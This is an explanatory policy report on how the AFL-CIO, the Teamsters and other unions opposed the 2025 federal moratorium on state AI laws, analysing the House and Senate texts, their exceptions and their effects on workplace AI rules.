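# The AFL-CIO and other labor unions against federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

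## The ten-year ban on state AI laws in the 2025 House budget bill

In 2025 and 2026, American labor unions opposed a series of federal proposals to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The first was a provision in a budget bill that the US House of Representatives passed on May 22, 2025. The provision, generally known as the moratorium, would have suspended most state and local AI laws for ten years, including the few that governed how employers use software to choose, rank and dismiss workers.

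The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO) is the largest federation of unions in the United States. In May 2025 it had 63 member unions representing 15 million workers, according to its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*. The member unions bargain with employers, and the federation does political work for them, which in Congress means lobbying members and writing to them before votes. It sent this letter before a vote to urge representatives to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Teamsters, a large union outside the federation, also opposed the moratorium.

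Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by federal law, which is supreme under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not do a certain thing. The moratorium took this form, and it included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Critics emphasized the lack of federal rules, but there are precedents. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute both favored federal preemption. Their paper *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) points to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state taxes on electronic commerce without creating a new federal regime.

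The House put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a procedure for changing federal spending, revenue or the debt limit, and it lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so a separate bill would have needed Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and if the presiding officer agrees, it takes 60 votes to keep the provision in.

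### The moratorium and its definitions

Section 43201 of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. Subsection (c) contained the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, presented it as a way to protect that investment from state laws that could endanger American technological leadership, according to *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

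For ten years from enactment, the main clause would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." New York City's rules on hiring software were therefore as exposed as any state's. The clause barred only enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but no state official could have applied them until 2035. Several summaries described a ban on enacting laws as well, including *House Proposal Would Block State AI Laws for 10 Years*, an article from SHRM, the human resources managers' association. The clause left it uncertain whether a worker's private lawsuit under a state AI law would count as enforcement by the state. One exception suggests that it would, because it lists civil liability among the burdens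 that a state could not place on AI alone.

The bill took its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal statute. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI and computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. It defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI.

The third term, "automated decision system," was the important one for employment. The bill defined it as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output to "materially influence or replace human decision making." Software that uses only ordinary statistics can meet this definition. It covers a program that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past hires, one that flags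 warehouse workers whose pace drops below a computed threshold, and one that recommends next week's shifts from last month's sales. It also covers systems that leave the final decision to a manager, because a ranking that the manager consults materially influences the decision.

Large employers increasingly use predictive software to decide whom to interview, hire, promote, discipline or dismiss, according to *How banning state regulation of AI harms workers* (2025), a fact sheet from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told SHRM that employers also use such systems to set pay and productivity quotas. A camera or location tracker that only records is not an automated decision system, so a state could have kept regulating it as long as no part of it ran on AI. But if software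 turned the recordings into a score for each worker, the moratorium would have covered a state law about the scoring.

### What the exceptions would have saved

The longer of the two exceptions was for state laws that help AI along. Such a law had to have as its "primary purpose and effect" either to remove legal obstacles to AI and ease its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people adopt it faster. A law that made it easier to test AI in some industry would qualify. (In *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts*, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress quoted these words as the purpose of the moratorium itself. They describe the state laws that would have survived it.)

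The same exception barred surviving state laws from imposing substantive requirements on AI, including those on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it "in the same manner" on comparable non-AI systems. Fees and bonds had to be reasonable, cost-based, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

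A generally applicable law treats AI like any other means of doing the same thing. For example, a statute might forbid racial discrimination in hiring by any method. Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the exception for such laws. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states would be "free" to use their fraud and deception laws against AI companies as long as those laws did not single out AI. Frazier and Thierer likewise listed the parts of the exception separately, as if a law needed to meet only one.

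The bill's drafters wrote "or" between removing obstacles and streamlining procedures, then joined the remaining conditions with "and." Read literally, this meant a state law had to meet every condition to qualify for the exception, including the one about promoting AI, and no civil rights act has promoting AI as its primary purpose. On that reading, the exception would not have protected any general law against job discrimination.

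A court might well have rejected that literal reading. Hardly any law is both generally applicable and mainly intended to promote AI, so the reading would leave the carve-out with almost no effect, a result judges try to avoid. Some judges also presume that Congress does not displace the states' ordinary powers unless it makes that intention clear, though lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption. A judge could also have found that a law against discrimination does not "regulate" AI, and so never reached the carve-out. Settling these questions would have taken litigation. The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) reports Kak's view that one could reasonably read an exception as sparing California's privacy law, but that nobody could count on the courts to agree.

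Even on the generous reading, the moratorium would have blocked laws written specifically for workplace software. An example from Frazier and Thierer shows this, though they meant it to show the opposite. They advised a state worried about biased lending software to strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending," which they considered technology-neutral. But automated decision systems were one of the three categories that the moratorium shielded, and a requirement passed the test only if it applied equally to something outside all three, such as a paper scorecard that a clerk fills in by hand. In hiring, likewise, a state could have forbidden discrimination by any method, but it could not have required an audit, a notice or a human review only when a computer made the recommendation.

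IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* concluded that state privacy laws would probably have lost their rules on automated decisions and kept the rest. The effect on biometric data laws such as Illinois's was in real doubt. The moratorium applied only to state and local law, so it could not have blocked Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, in cases involving AI, although an employment lawyer quoted by SHRM wondered whether it would. Whether it would have blocked the state equivalents of Title VII in such cases was an open question.

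The other exception covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, a computer-generated comparison of the two versions, shows that the first committee draft lacked this exception. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The exception would also have preserved the criminal parts of state deepfake laws. Workers would have gained little from it, because the laws on employers' use of AI rely on civil remedies. Colorado, for instance, let only the state attorney general enforce its AI law. To keep such a law in force, a state would have had to make the employer's violation a crime.

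The revised draft also added the words about interstate commerce. They may have exempted laws about a tool that a city built for its own use, but probably not laws about the personnel software that vendors sell across the country. Only the text that the House passed limited the moratorium to laws "of that State," which left state officials free to enforce federal laws.

### State AI laws in spring 2025

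Counts of these laws vary several-fold depending on what they include. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the tracking firm MultiState, counts 99 state AI laws enacted out of 635 bills in 2024, and 136 out of 1,136 in 2025 up to late November. In *Proposed State AI Rule Ban Could Alter Employer Compliance*, the employment specialists Blair, Ebbink and Lawes (2025) cite a lower count of more than 550 bills in at least 45 states by early June, from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states in 2025, of which legislatures passed 20.

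The larger totals overstate what the moratorium would have stopped. According to the Center for American Progress, most of the enacted laws were minor or were the kind AI companies welcome, such as measures to promote adoption or training. It cited a tracker with stricter criteria that listed only five laws governing private companies' use of AI across industries.

Only a handful of these laws governed personnel decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Illinois already had a law on AI analysis of video interviews, and a broader one, House Bill 3773, was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. According to Littler's *What Does the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Legislative and Regulatory Landscape Look Like*,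 the newer law forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge, or to use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected class. It also requires them to tell employees when AI plays a part in such decisions. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with algorithmic bias in employment and other fields and was to take effect in February 2026. Polis, a Democrat, nonetheless supported a federal moratorium, though he suggested that it last two to four years.

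New York's audit requirement would have become unenforceable the day the bill became law, because employers do not have to commission audits of human interviewers. Illinois's requirement to notify employees would also have become unenforceable. The state's older ban on discrimination by any method might have survived, depending on how the dispute over "and" was resolved.

Blair and colleagues listed three more state proposals that were pending: California's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated automated decisions about workers; a Vermont bill to restrict electronic monitoring of employees; and a plan by New York's governor to make larger employers report layoffs caused by AI.

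In May 2025, the moratorium would have taken away few protections that workers could already use. It chiefly threatened the states' power to create them. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, was already in force, but an audit by the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in its enforcement, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported. A federal court suspended enforcement of Colorado's law in April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued, according to DarrowEverett's *Patchwork AI Hiring Laws Create Rising Compliance Risks for Employers*.

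### From committee to House passage

The Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on May 11, 2025, and began debating it on May 13. Democrats tried and failed to remove the moratorium. On May 14 the committee voted 29 to 24, along party lines, to approve the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium and auctions of radio spectrum. It had held no hearing on the moratorium. A subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, the day before the House voted on the bill.

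The Budget Committee, which combines the other committees' work into one bill, voted the measure down on May 16, then sent it to the full House on May 20. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, asked the Rules Committee to strike the moratorium, and the committee refused. It voted 8 to 4 to recommend a closed rule, which prevents amendments on the floor, according to its *House Report 119-113*.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars for June 5, 2025* (2025). Because of the closed rule, no representative cast a floor vote on the moratorium alone. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages and also covered tax cuts, Medicaid and border enforcement, so the vote is very weak evidence of how many members wanted to suspend state AI laws, or even knew that the bill would do so. The bill then went to the Senate, where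 Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

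## The unions' case on workplace surveillance and automated decisions, May–June 2025

On May 21, the day before the House vote, Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, wrote to representatives for the federation. On June 18 the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to senators with 32 other labor organizations, including the Service Employees, the Auto Workers, National Nurses United, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the NFL Players Association. In both letters, the federation asked Congress to remove the moratorium and called it one of many reasons to oppose the whole bill.

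Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wrote to senators separately on June 25, on behalf of 1.3 million members, and published an article on the Fox News website the same day. In the article, *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*, O'Brien (2025) asked senators to strike the moratorium and "improve the bill," a smaller request than the AFL-CIO's. He also relied much more on states' rights, an argument suited to Republican readers.

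The AFL-CIO's examples ranged from nurses' schedules to writers' stolen work. O'Brien wrote mainly about jobs lost to driverless trucks, delivery drones, and fully automated ports and warehouses. The Teamsters gave less attention to surveillance and hiring software, but mentioned both in *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, their campaign to get supporters to email senators.

Aurora Innovation had already begun running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and reported more than 1,200 commercial miles without an incident, according to The Dallas Express (2025). Two Texas bills to require a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle had failed in the legislature. Texas therefore had no such rule for Congress to suspend, but the Teamsters stood to lose the chance to try again there. The House text would have blocked a rule for autonomous trucks alone, because such a truck is hardware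 that runs partly on AI. A rule requiring a licensed driver in every heavy truck might have survived as a generally applicable law.

### Surveillance and the pace of work

The AFL-CIO told representatives that technology was making warehouses unsafe and that employers monitored warehouse workers in bathrooms and in private spaces outside work. Neither of its letters cites a source for these or any other examples. In its June 26 fact sheet, the Economic Policy Institute added that employers could use monitoring against workers who organize or complain about safety. It quoted a school bus driver who told researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that the cameras were meant to protect children but managers used the footage in personnel matters.

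There is good evidence that workplace monitoring is common. For *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2024) designed a survey that YouGov gave to a nationally representative sample of 1,273 American workers in July 2024. In the survey, 68.5 percent reported at least one form of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. About 45 percent reported cameras, 37 percent productivity tracking and 27 percent location tracking. These figures reflect workers' perceptions, and because employers mostly do not have to disclose monitoring, some workers will have missed it or reported monitoring that did not exist.

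The survey also links productivity tracking to unsafe work, though the evidence is weaker. Among workers who said their employer tracked their productivity all the time, 46 percent said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15 percent of those who reported no tracking. About 9 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second had been injured at work in the past year. The gap in injuries persisted after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, at 9.6 percent against 5.2 percent. Only about 7 percent of the sample, roughly 90 people, reported any injury, so the comparison rests on small numbers. A single survey also cannot rule out that employers track productivity more closely in jobs that are already fast and dangerous.

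Hertel-Fernandez found that monitoring was strongly associated with injuries and excessive pace when workers thought it was meant to discipline them or stop them from raising problems, but not when they thought it was meant for safety or to improve their performance. Union members reported more monitoring than other workers (85 percent versus 64 percent) and were also more likely to say that it protected their safety. These findings support setting rules for how employers use monitoring, or bargaining over it, more than they support eliminating it.

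On warehouses, Hertel-Fernandez points to a survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon workers at more than 400 facilities, who reported high injury rates and more monitoring than in other jobs. Washington State's labor regulator also cited Amazon for forcing workers to move at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company. The claim about unsafe warehouses therefore has some independent support, but the letters give no evidence for the claim about bathrooms.

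Managers reported even more use of such software than workers did. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), written for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports a telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, at firms with 20 or more workers. In the United States, 90 percent said that their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, said in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, that 55 percent of American firms monitored workers' conversations.

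The 90 percent figure does not measure the share of firms whose tools the moratorium would have shielded from state law. In its policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD explains that its definition is broad and that the tools need not involve AI. The definition covers software that only records hours, which would not have been an automated decision system under the House bill.

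The managers were also more positive than the unions. Across the six countries, 60 percent said the tools improved their decisions, and American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias. But nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28 percent), decisions whose logic they could not follow (27 percent), and poor protection of workers' health (27 percent).

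### Hiring, scheduling, firing and pay

The unions' letters warned that discriminatory hiring algorithms could put whole groups at a permanent disadvantage. The leading court test of that claim is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

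One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and from an application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." The plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools have a disparate impact, meaning that they disproportionately screen out older, Black, female and disabled applicants, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the decisions.

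On May 16, 2025, five days before the AFL-CIO's first letter, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. She applied a standard she described as close to plausibility and decided that the applicants' claims were similar enough to notify others of the case. She did not decide whether the software discriminated.

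Eighteen months later there was still no such finding. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company argued that for most of them there was no evidence that its AI had scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It added that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

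So far, research has supported the worry about bias more than the courts have. The Economic Policy Institute linked to an experiment in which language models ranking résumés preferred those with white- and male-associated names, but that doesn't show what employers' own systems do. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), a second-hand source, reports that a later Stanford study found clear racial disparities in how one vendor's algorithm screened 4 million real applications for 156 employers. The vendor's own audits, which pooled the data, had shown no bias. If this account is right, a law that only requires an audit can leave such bias undetected.

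Automated scheduling is better documented than automated firing. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 34 percent of workers said that a computer system set their schedules all or some of the time. The share was 52 percent among Black workers, 46 percent among Hispanic workers and 30 percent among white workers, a gap he attributes to the occupations and industries in which they work. The AFL-CIO listed "algorithmic firing" among real-world harms, but neither his survey nor the OECD's measured dismissals. The OECD's closest figure is that 14 percent of firms across the six countries it surveyed used software to sanction poor performance.

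The AFL-CIO mentioned "wage manipulation" only in passing, and the Economic Policy Institute supplied the argument. The institute wrote that some companies use algorithms to find the lowest pay each worker will accept for a task, and that the practice could spread from gig work to every industry. The research it linked to was about gig work, and it gave no figure for how many employers outside gig work set wages this way.

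### Professional judgment, and who should regulate it

Some of the unions' examples concerned software that overrides trained people. The May letter described nurses whose schedules and patient assignments came from "secret algorithms." The June letter, signed by National Nurses United, warned that technology at the bedside was replacing clinical judgment and deskilling nurses. In both letters, the unions said that some people were trying to substitute AI for teachers' skill and that automation could remove the "human in charge" from transport. They also accused the government of trying to replace laid-off federal workers with "shoddy" AI systems.

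The unions asserted all of this without giving numbers or naming a hospital, school or agency. Health care support workers do report especially high levels of automated management in survey evidence, which fits the complaint about scheduling but is not evidence about patient care. The legal concern was better founded, because a state law giving nurses the right to override an algorithm's recommendation applies only when there is an algorithm, so the moratorium would have blocked it even on a generous reading.

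Both letters called the states "our last line of defense" because Congress had passed no meaningful AI law. They noted that all 50 states had introduced AI measures and around 40 had passed some, although very few of those laws dealt with employers. The "last line of defense" claim also overlooks federal agencies. Hertel-Fernandez points out that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for instance, already has the power to set a standard on automated management. But it had not done so, and the Economic Policy Institute argued that the Trump administration was also weakening enforcement of discrimination laws. In practice, the unions were largely right that new rules for workplace software would have to come from the states.

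They also objected to the length of the ban. The AFL-CIO wrote that nobody could predict what AI would do to workers next year, "let alone over the next ten years." Congress could have lifted the moratorium early if serious harms appeared, but only by passing another law, and the unions complained that Congress was not passing AI laws.

The May letter also argued against the exception for criminal penalties. Calemine wrote that a state that wanted to address any problem with AI would have to make it a crime, which would leave ordinary people without rights they could enforce themselves. This is a good point, because a prosecutor decides whether to bring a criminal case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a worker can bring a civil claim and win on the balance of the evidence. Employers are unlikely to have preferred criminal penalties either, since failing to give job applicants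 a notice is poorly suited to prosecution. The June letter dropped the argument and only called the exceptions too narrow.

### Two workplace laws under the House text

The exceptions were narrower for some state laws than for others. Illinois's law on AI in employment and California's law on warehouse quotas both protect workers from decisions that software often makes, but only the Illinois law mentions AI.

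The Illinois law, *Public Act 103-0804*, added three AI rules to the state's Human Rights Act, on discriminatory effects, zip codes used as proxies, and notice. Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that ranks job applicants fits both this definition and the House's, so the moratorium's main clause would have applied to the law.

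The law would then have needed an exception to avoid preemption. Read literally, the longer exception would not cover it, because the law's purpose is not to promote AI. *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reads the exception more loosely. Even on that reading, the notice rule and the rule on zip codes would not qualify, because neither applies to comparable systems without AI.

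The ban on discriminatory effects is a closer case, because it is part of an act that forbids discrimination by any method. But the act's older clause bars employers from acting "on the basis of unlawful discrimination," while the new one covers AI that merely "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination," as quoted in Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). An employer could therefore have argued that Illinois held software to a stricter standard than human managers.

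The criminal exception would not have helped because the Human Rights Act treats a breach as a civil rights violation, and the amendment created no enforcement scheme of its own, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The law firm Goodwin also concluded, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), that the bill would preempt Illinois's AI laws. The amendment took effect on January 1, 2026, so if Congress had enacted the House text in summer 2025, the state could not have enforced the AI-specific parts before 2035.

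California's warehouse law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas in writing. It forbids quotas that would prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks or using the bathroom, whether a supervisor or a computer sets the pace. A court could well have found that the law regulates quotas and not automated decision systems, so the moratorium would not have applied. If a court instead treated a challenge to quota-setting software as regulation of that software, the law would still have met the requirement of equal treatment. Only the literal reading, under which the law had to promote AI, would have stopped the state from enforcing it against such software.

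California's quota law would probably have survived, but most of the Illinois amendment would not have. States could not have required an employer to explain the algorithm that sets the speed of work. But the AFL-CIO's claim that the exceptions would save no "actual guardrails" was too strong, because states could still have limited how fast an employer may make people work.

### The case for preemption and the unions' replies

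Supporters of the moratorium had a serious argument that differing state laws would burden companies whose software is used across state lines. Frazier and Thierer warned of a "patchwork of conflicting and costly" state and local rules, as IAPP reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws." Workday is one such company. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and a company witness testified that people submitted over 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024. If each state defines AI differently and requires a different audit and notice, a vendor must build for every state's rules or follow the strictest ones everywhere.

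In the second case, one state's legislature in effect makes policy for the others. The *Mobley* litigation later provided an example. In June 2026 the court let applicants who lived and had sought jobs outside California sue Workday under California's discrimination law, because they alleged that the company ran its screening from its California headquarters. The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* thought the ruling significant for its reach beyond California. However, the law was a general discrimination law, the kind that supporters of the moratorium said they wanted to keep.

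The unions' letters did not address compliance costs. The unions called the states "laboratories of democracy," which is an argument for tolerating some variety, and the Economic Policy Institute said that Congress should adopt federal standards through the normal legislative process. The unions' best reply was to Lutnick's promise of "a single national standard," because the House bill did not contain one. It would have freed vendors from fifty sets of state rules without creating any federal rules to protect workers.

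These costs are hardest on small firms, since an audit or a lawyer's advice can cost a company with 20 employees nearly as much as one with 2,000. Illinois's Human Rights Act covers anyone who employs even one person in the state for 20 weeks of the year. The unions addressed this concern only indirectly, by presenting the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies. A state can solve much of the problem with a size threshold, as California did for warehouses. A threshold would still cover the workplaces where monitoring is most common. At organizations with 1,000 or more people, 88 percent of workers reported monitoring, compared with 43 percent at those with fewer than ten.

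Frazier and Thierer also argued that state rules could hold back American AI just as competition with China was intensifying. A large home market helps pay for research, so rules that slow adoption could also slow development. The AFL-CIO accepted that AI could raise productivity, but replied that a choice between no rules and criminal law was "no way for industry to innovate." The argument about China is strongest against state rules on how companies build their most capable models, and much weaker against a rule that job applicants must be told when software has ranked them. The moratorium did not distinguish between these kinds of rules.

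The supporters' last argument was that laws on discrimination, wages, safety and union rights already protected workers. *Mobley* is good evidence for this. A court has allowed old statutes to cover a new kind of software and its vendor, with no AI law involved, and the moratorium could not have affected the federal claims. But the case also shows how hard those statutes are to use. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive, a trade news site. After more than three years of litigation, the parties were still disputing whether the software had scored most of the people who joined the age claim, and the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include applicants' ages.

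The Economic Policy Institute likewise argued that workers who do not know their employer is watching them will struggle to defend themselves against retaliation or wrongful dismissal. AI-specific notice rules, which the moratorium would have blocked, are meant to fix this.

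## The Senate rewrite, the failed compromise and the 99–1 vote, June–July 2025

The House text would probably have violated the Byrd rule because a ban on enforcing state laws, by itself, neither spends nor raises federal money, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of a grant. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, explains that a reconciliation bill may attach conditions to the money it spends only if each is a "necessary term or condition" of that spending.

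The text Cruz released on June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, through which the Commerce Department had allocated $42.45 billion to states to extend internet service. To qualify, states would have to pause their AI rules. By the next day, a spokesperson for Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had signaled opposition, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

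### Whether all the broadband money was at risk

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the Byrd rule, first approved Cruz's approach on the weekend of June 21. In a revised text published on June 25, the committee called the ban a "temporary pause." Cruz said the pause was voluntary and bound only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still held "$42 billion in BEAD funding hostage" (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

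The June 25 wording supported Cantwell's view that the condition applied to money already allocated to states. It withheld any money "made available to carry out this section" from states that did not comply, and, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, "this section" was the statute behind the whole program. The Commerce Department had already committed the old money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks, and the condition could have applied at that second step. Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not have paid its builders until it certified that it had paused such laws, even if it never asked for new money.

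The parliamentarian reopened the review and asked for a rewrite. On June 27 she approved the provision "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million," according to a statement by Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz's staff then narrowed the text, and the final version imposed no conditions on states that declined the new money.

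A state that took the money and then broke the condition could still have lost far more than its share of the $500 million, because the Commerce Department could have withdrawn "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase that did not distinguish earlier funding from new funding. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, had identified this risk in an earlier draft. They also concluded that companies could probably sue to enforce the pause, so a participating state could not have relied on the Commerce Department being lenient.

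Cruz's office accepted that states taking the extra money could lose their other BEAD funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell now argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the money by refusing to approve their broadband plans. The final text did not expressly give Lutnick that power, but states needed federal approval before spending their allocations, so her fear had some basis.

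As the condition narrowed, it became less useful to companies that wanted uniform rules. The text set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements, leaving $475 million, an average of less than $10 million per state. Illinois could have turned down its share and kept its law on AI in employment, and software vendors would still have faced different rules in different states. Lutnick's promise of a "single national standard" made sense only if nearly every state had to take part.

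### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium mainly to preserve state laws that protect children online and laws that protect performers from imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, protects recording artists against AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on amendment 2602, which cut the moratorium from ten years to five and rewrote the exceptions.

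The amendment's full text appears in the Congressional Record (2025). Participating states could still enforce generally applicable laws, such as those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as "a body of common law." But these laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and only to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes. The amendment did not define an undue burden.

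Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, doubted that the compromise wording would save the laws Blackburn cared about. A comma separates the burden test from the list of examples, which suggests that the test applies to every item. They thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test, because it targets AI almost exclusively and so its burden falls disproportionately on AI. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the new wording only clarified an exemption that already covered civil rights law and common-law remedies. However, the earlier Senate draft had exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test.

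The compromise was better for workers than the House text in one respect. The House text could be read to exempt a generally applicable law, such as a discrimination law, only if it also promoted AI. The compromise ruled out that reading by putting "or" between the exception for laws that promote AI and the exception for generally applicable laws. Its list of examples did not mention discrimination, wages or workplace safety, but general laws that weren't listed could also qualify. They would then have had to pass the burden test, and a vendor such as Workday might have argued that liability for screening applicants at thousands of companies was an undue burden on its software.

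For rules written only for workplace AI, the amendment's one improvement was the shorter pause. Illinois requires employers to tell workers about the use of AI in personnel decisions. If the state had taken the money, it could not have enforced that requirement until 2030. The amendment also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties.

### The AFL-CIO's letter of June 30

The day after the deal, the AFL-CIO urged senators to reject it and vote instead for amendment 2763, by Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, which would remove the provision entirely. In *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*, Calemine acknowledged the shorter pause but called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version in a big way" because states could no longer enforce even "long-standing common law" against AI abuses if that law placed an undue or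 disproportionate burden on technology companies.

Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes most of the rules on negligence and invasion of privacy. The pause might not have covered it. The main clause suspended "any law or regulation" that regulates AI, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boating safety statute did not preempt common-law claims. As with the House text, a private lawsuit also might not have counted as state enforcement. But listing common law among the exceptions implied that the pause would otherwise cover it, and a company facing a lawsuit would have argued this.

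Calemine was also right that the burden test applied to common law. The test comes directly after those words, so it covers them even if a court decided it did not cover the rest of the list. The earlier Senate draft had no such test, so the compromise would have given companies a new defense.

It is unclear how often that defense would have worked. Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that such a general body of law would burden AI disproportionately, because the same negligence rule applies to a faulty ladder and a faulty scheduling program. A company could still have argued that a particular claim was "undue," which would have made lawsuits slower and more expensive. Calemine was therefore right to warn of a new obstacle, but "dangerously worse" was an exaggeration because the pause would have lasted half as long.

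The letter was less accurate about the amendment's reach. Calemine wrote that either version would stop or block existing AI legislation in about 40 states, but he did not mention that the compromise bound only states that took the new money. He also left out workplace surveillance and hiring software, the subjects of the federation's earlier letters, and warned mainly about fraud, privacy and negligence. Those dangers affected consumers as much as workers and were closer to the undecided Republicans' concerns.

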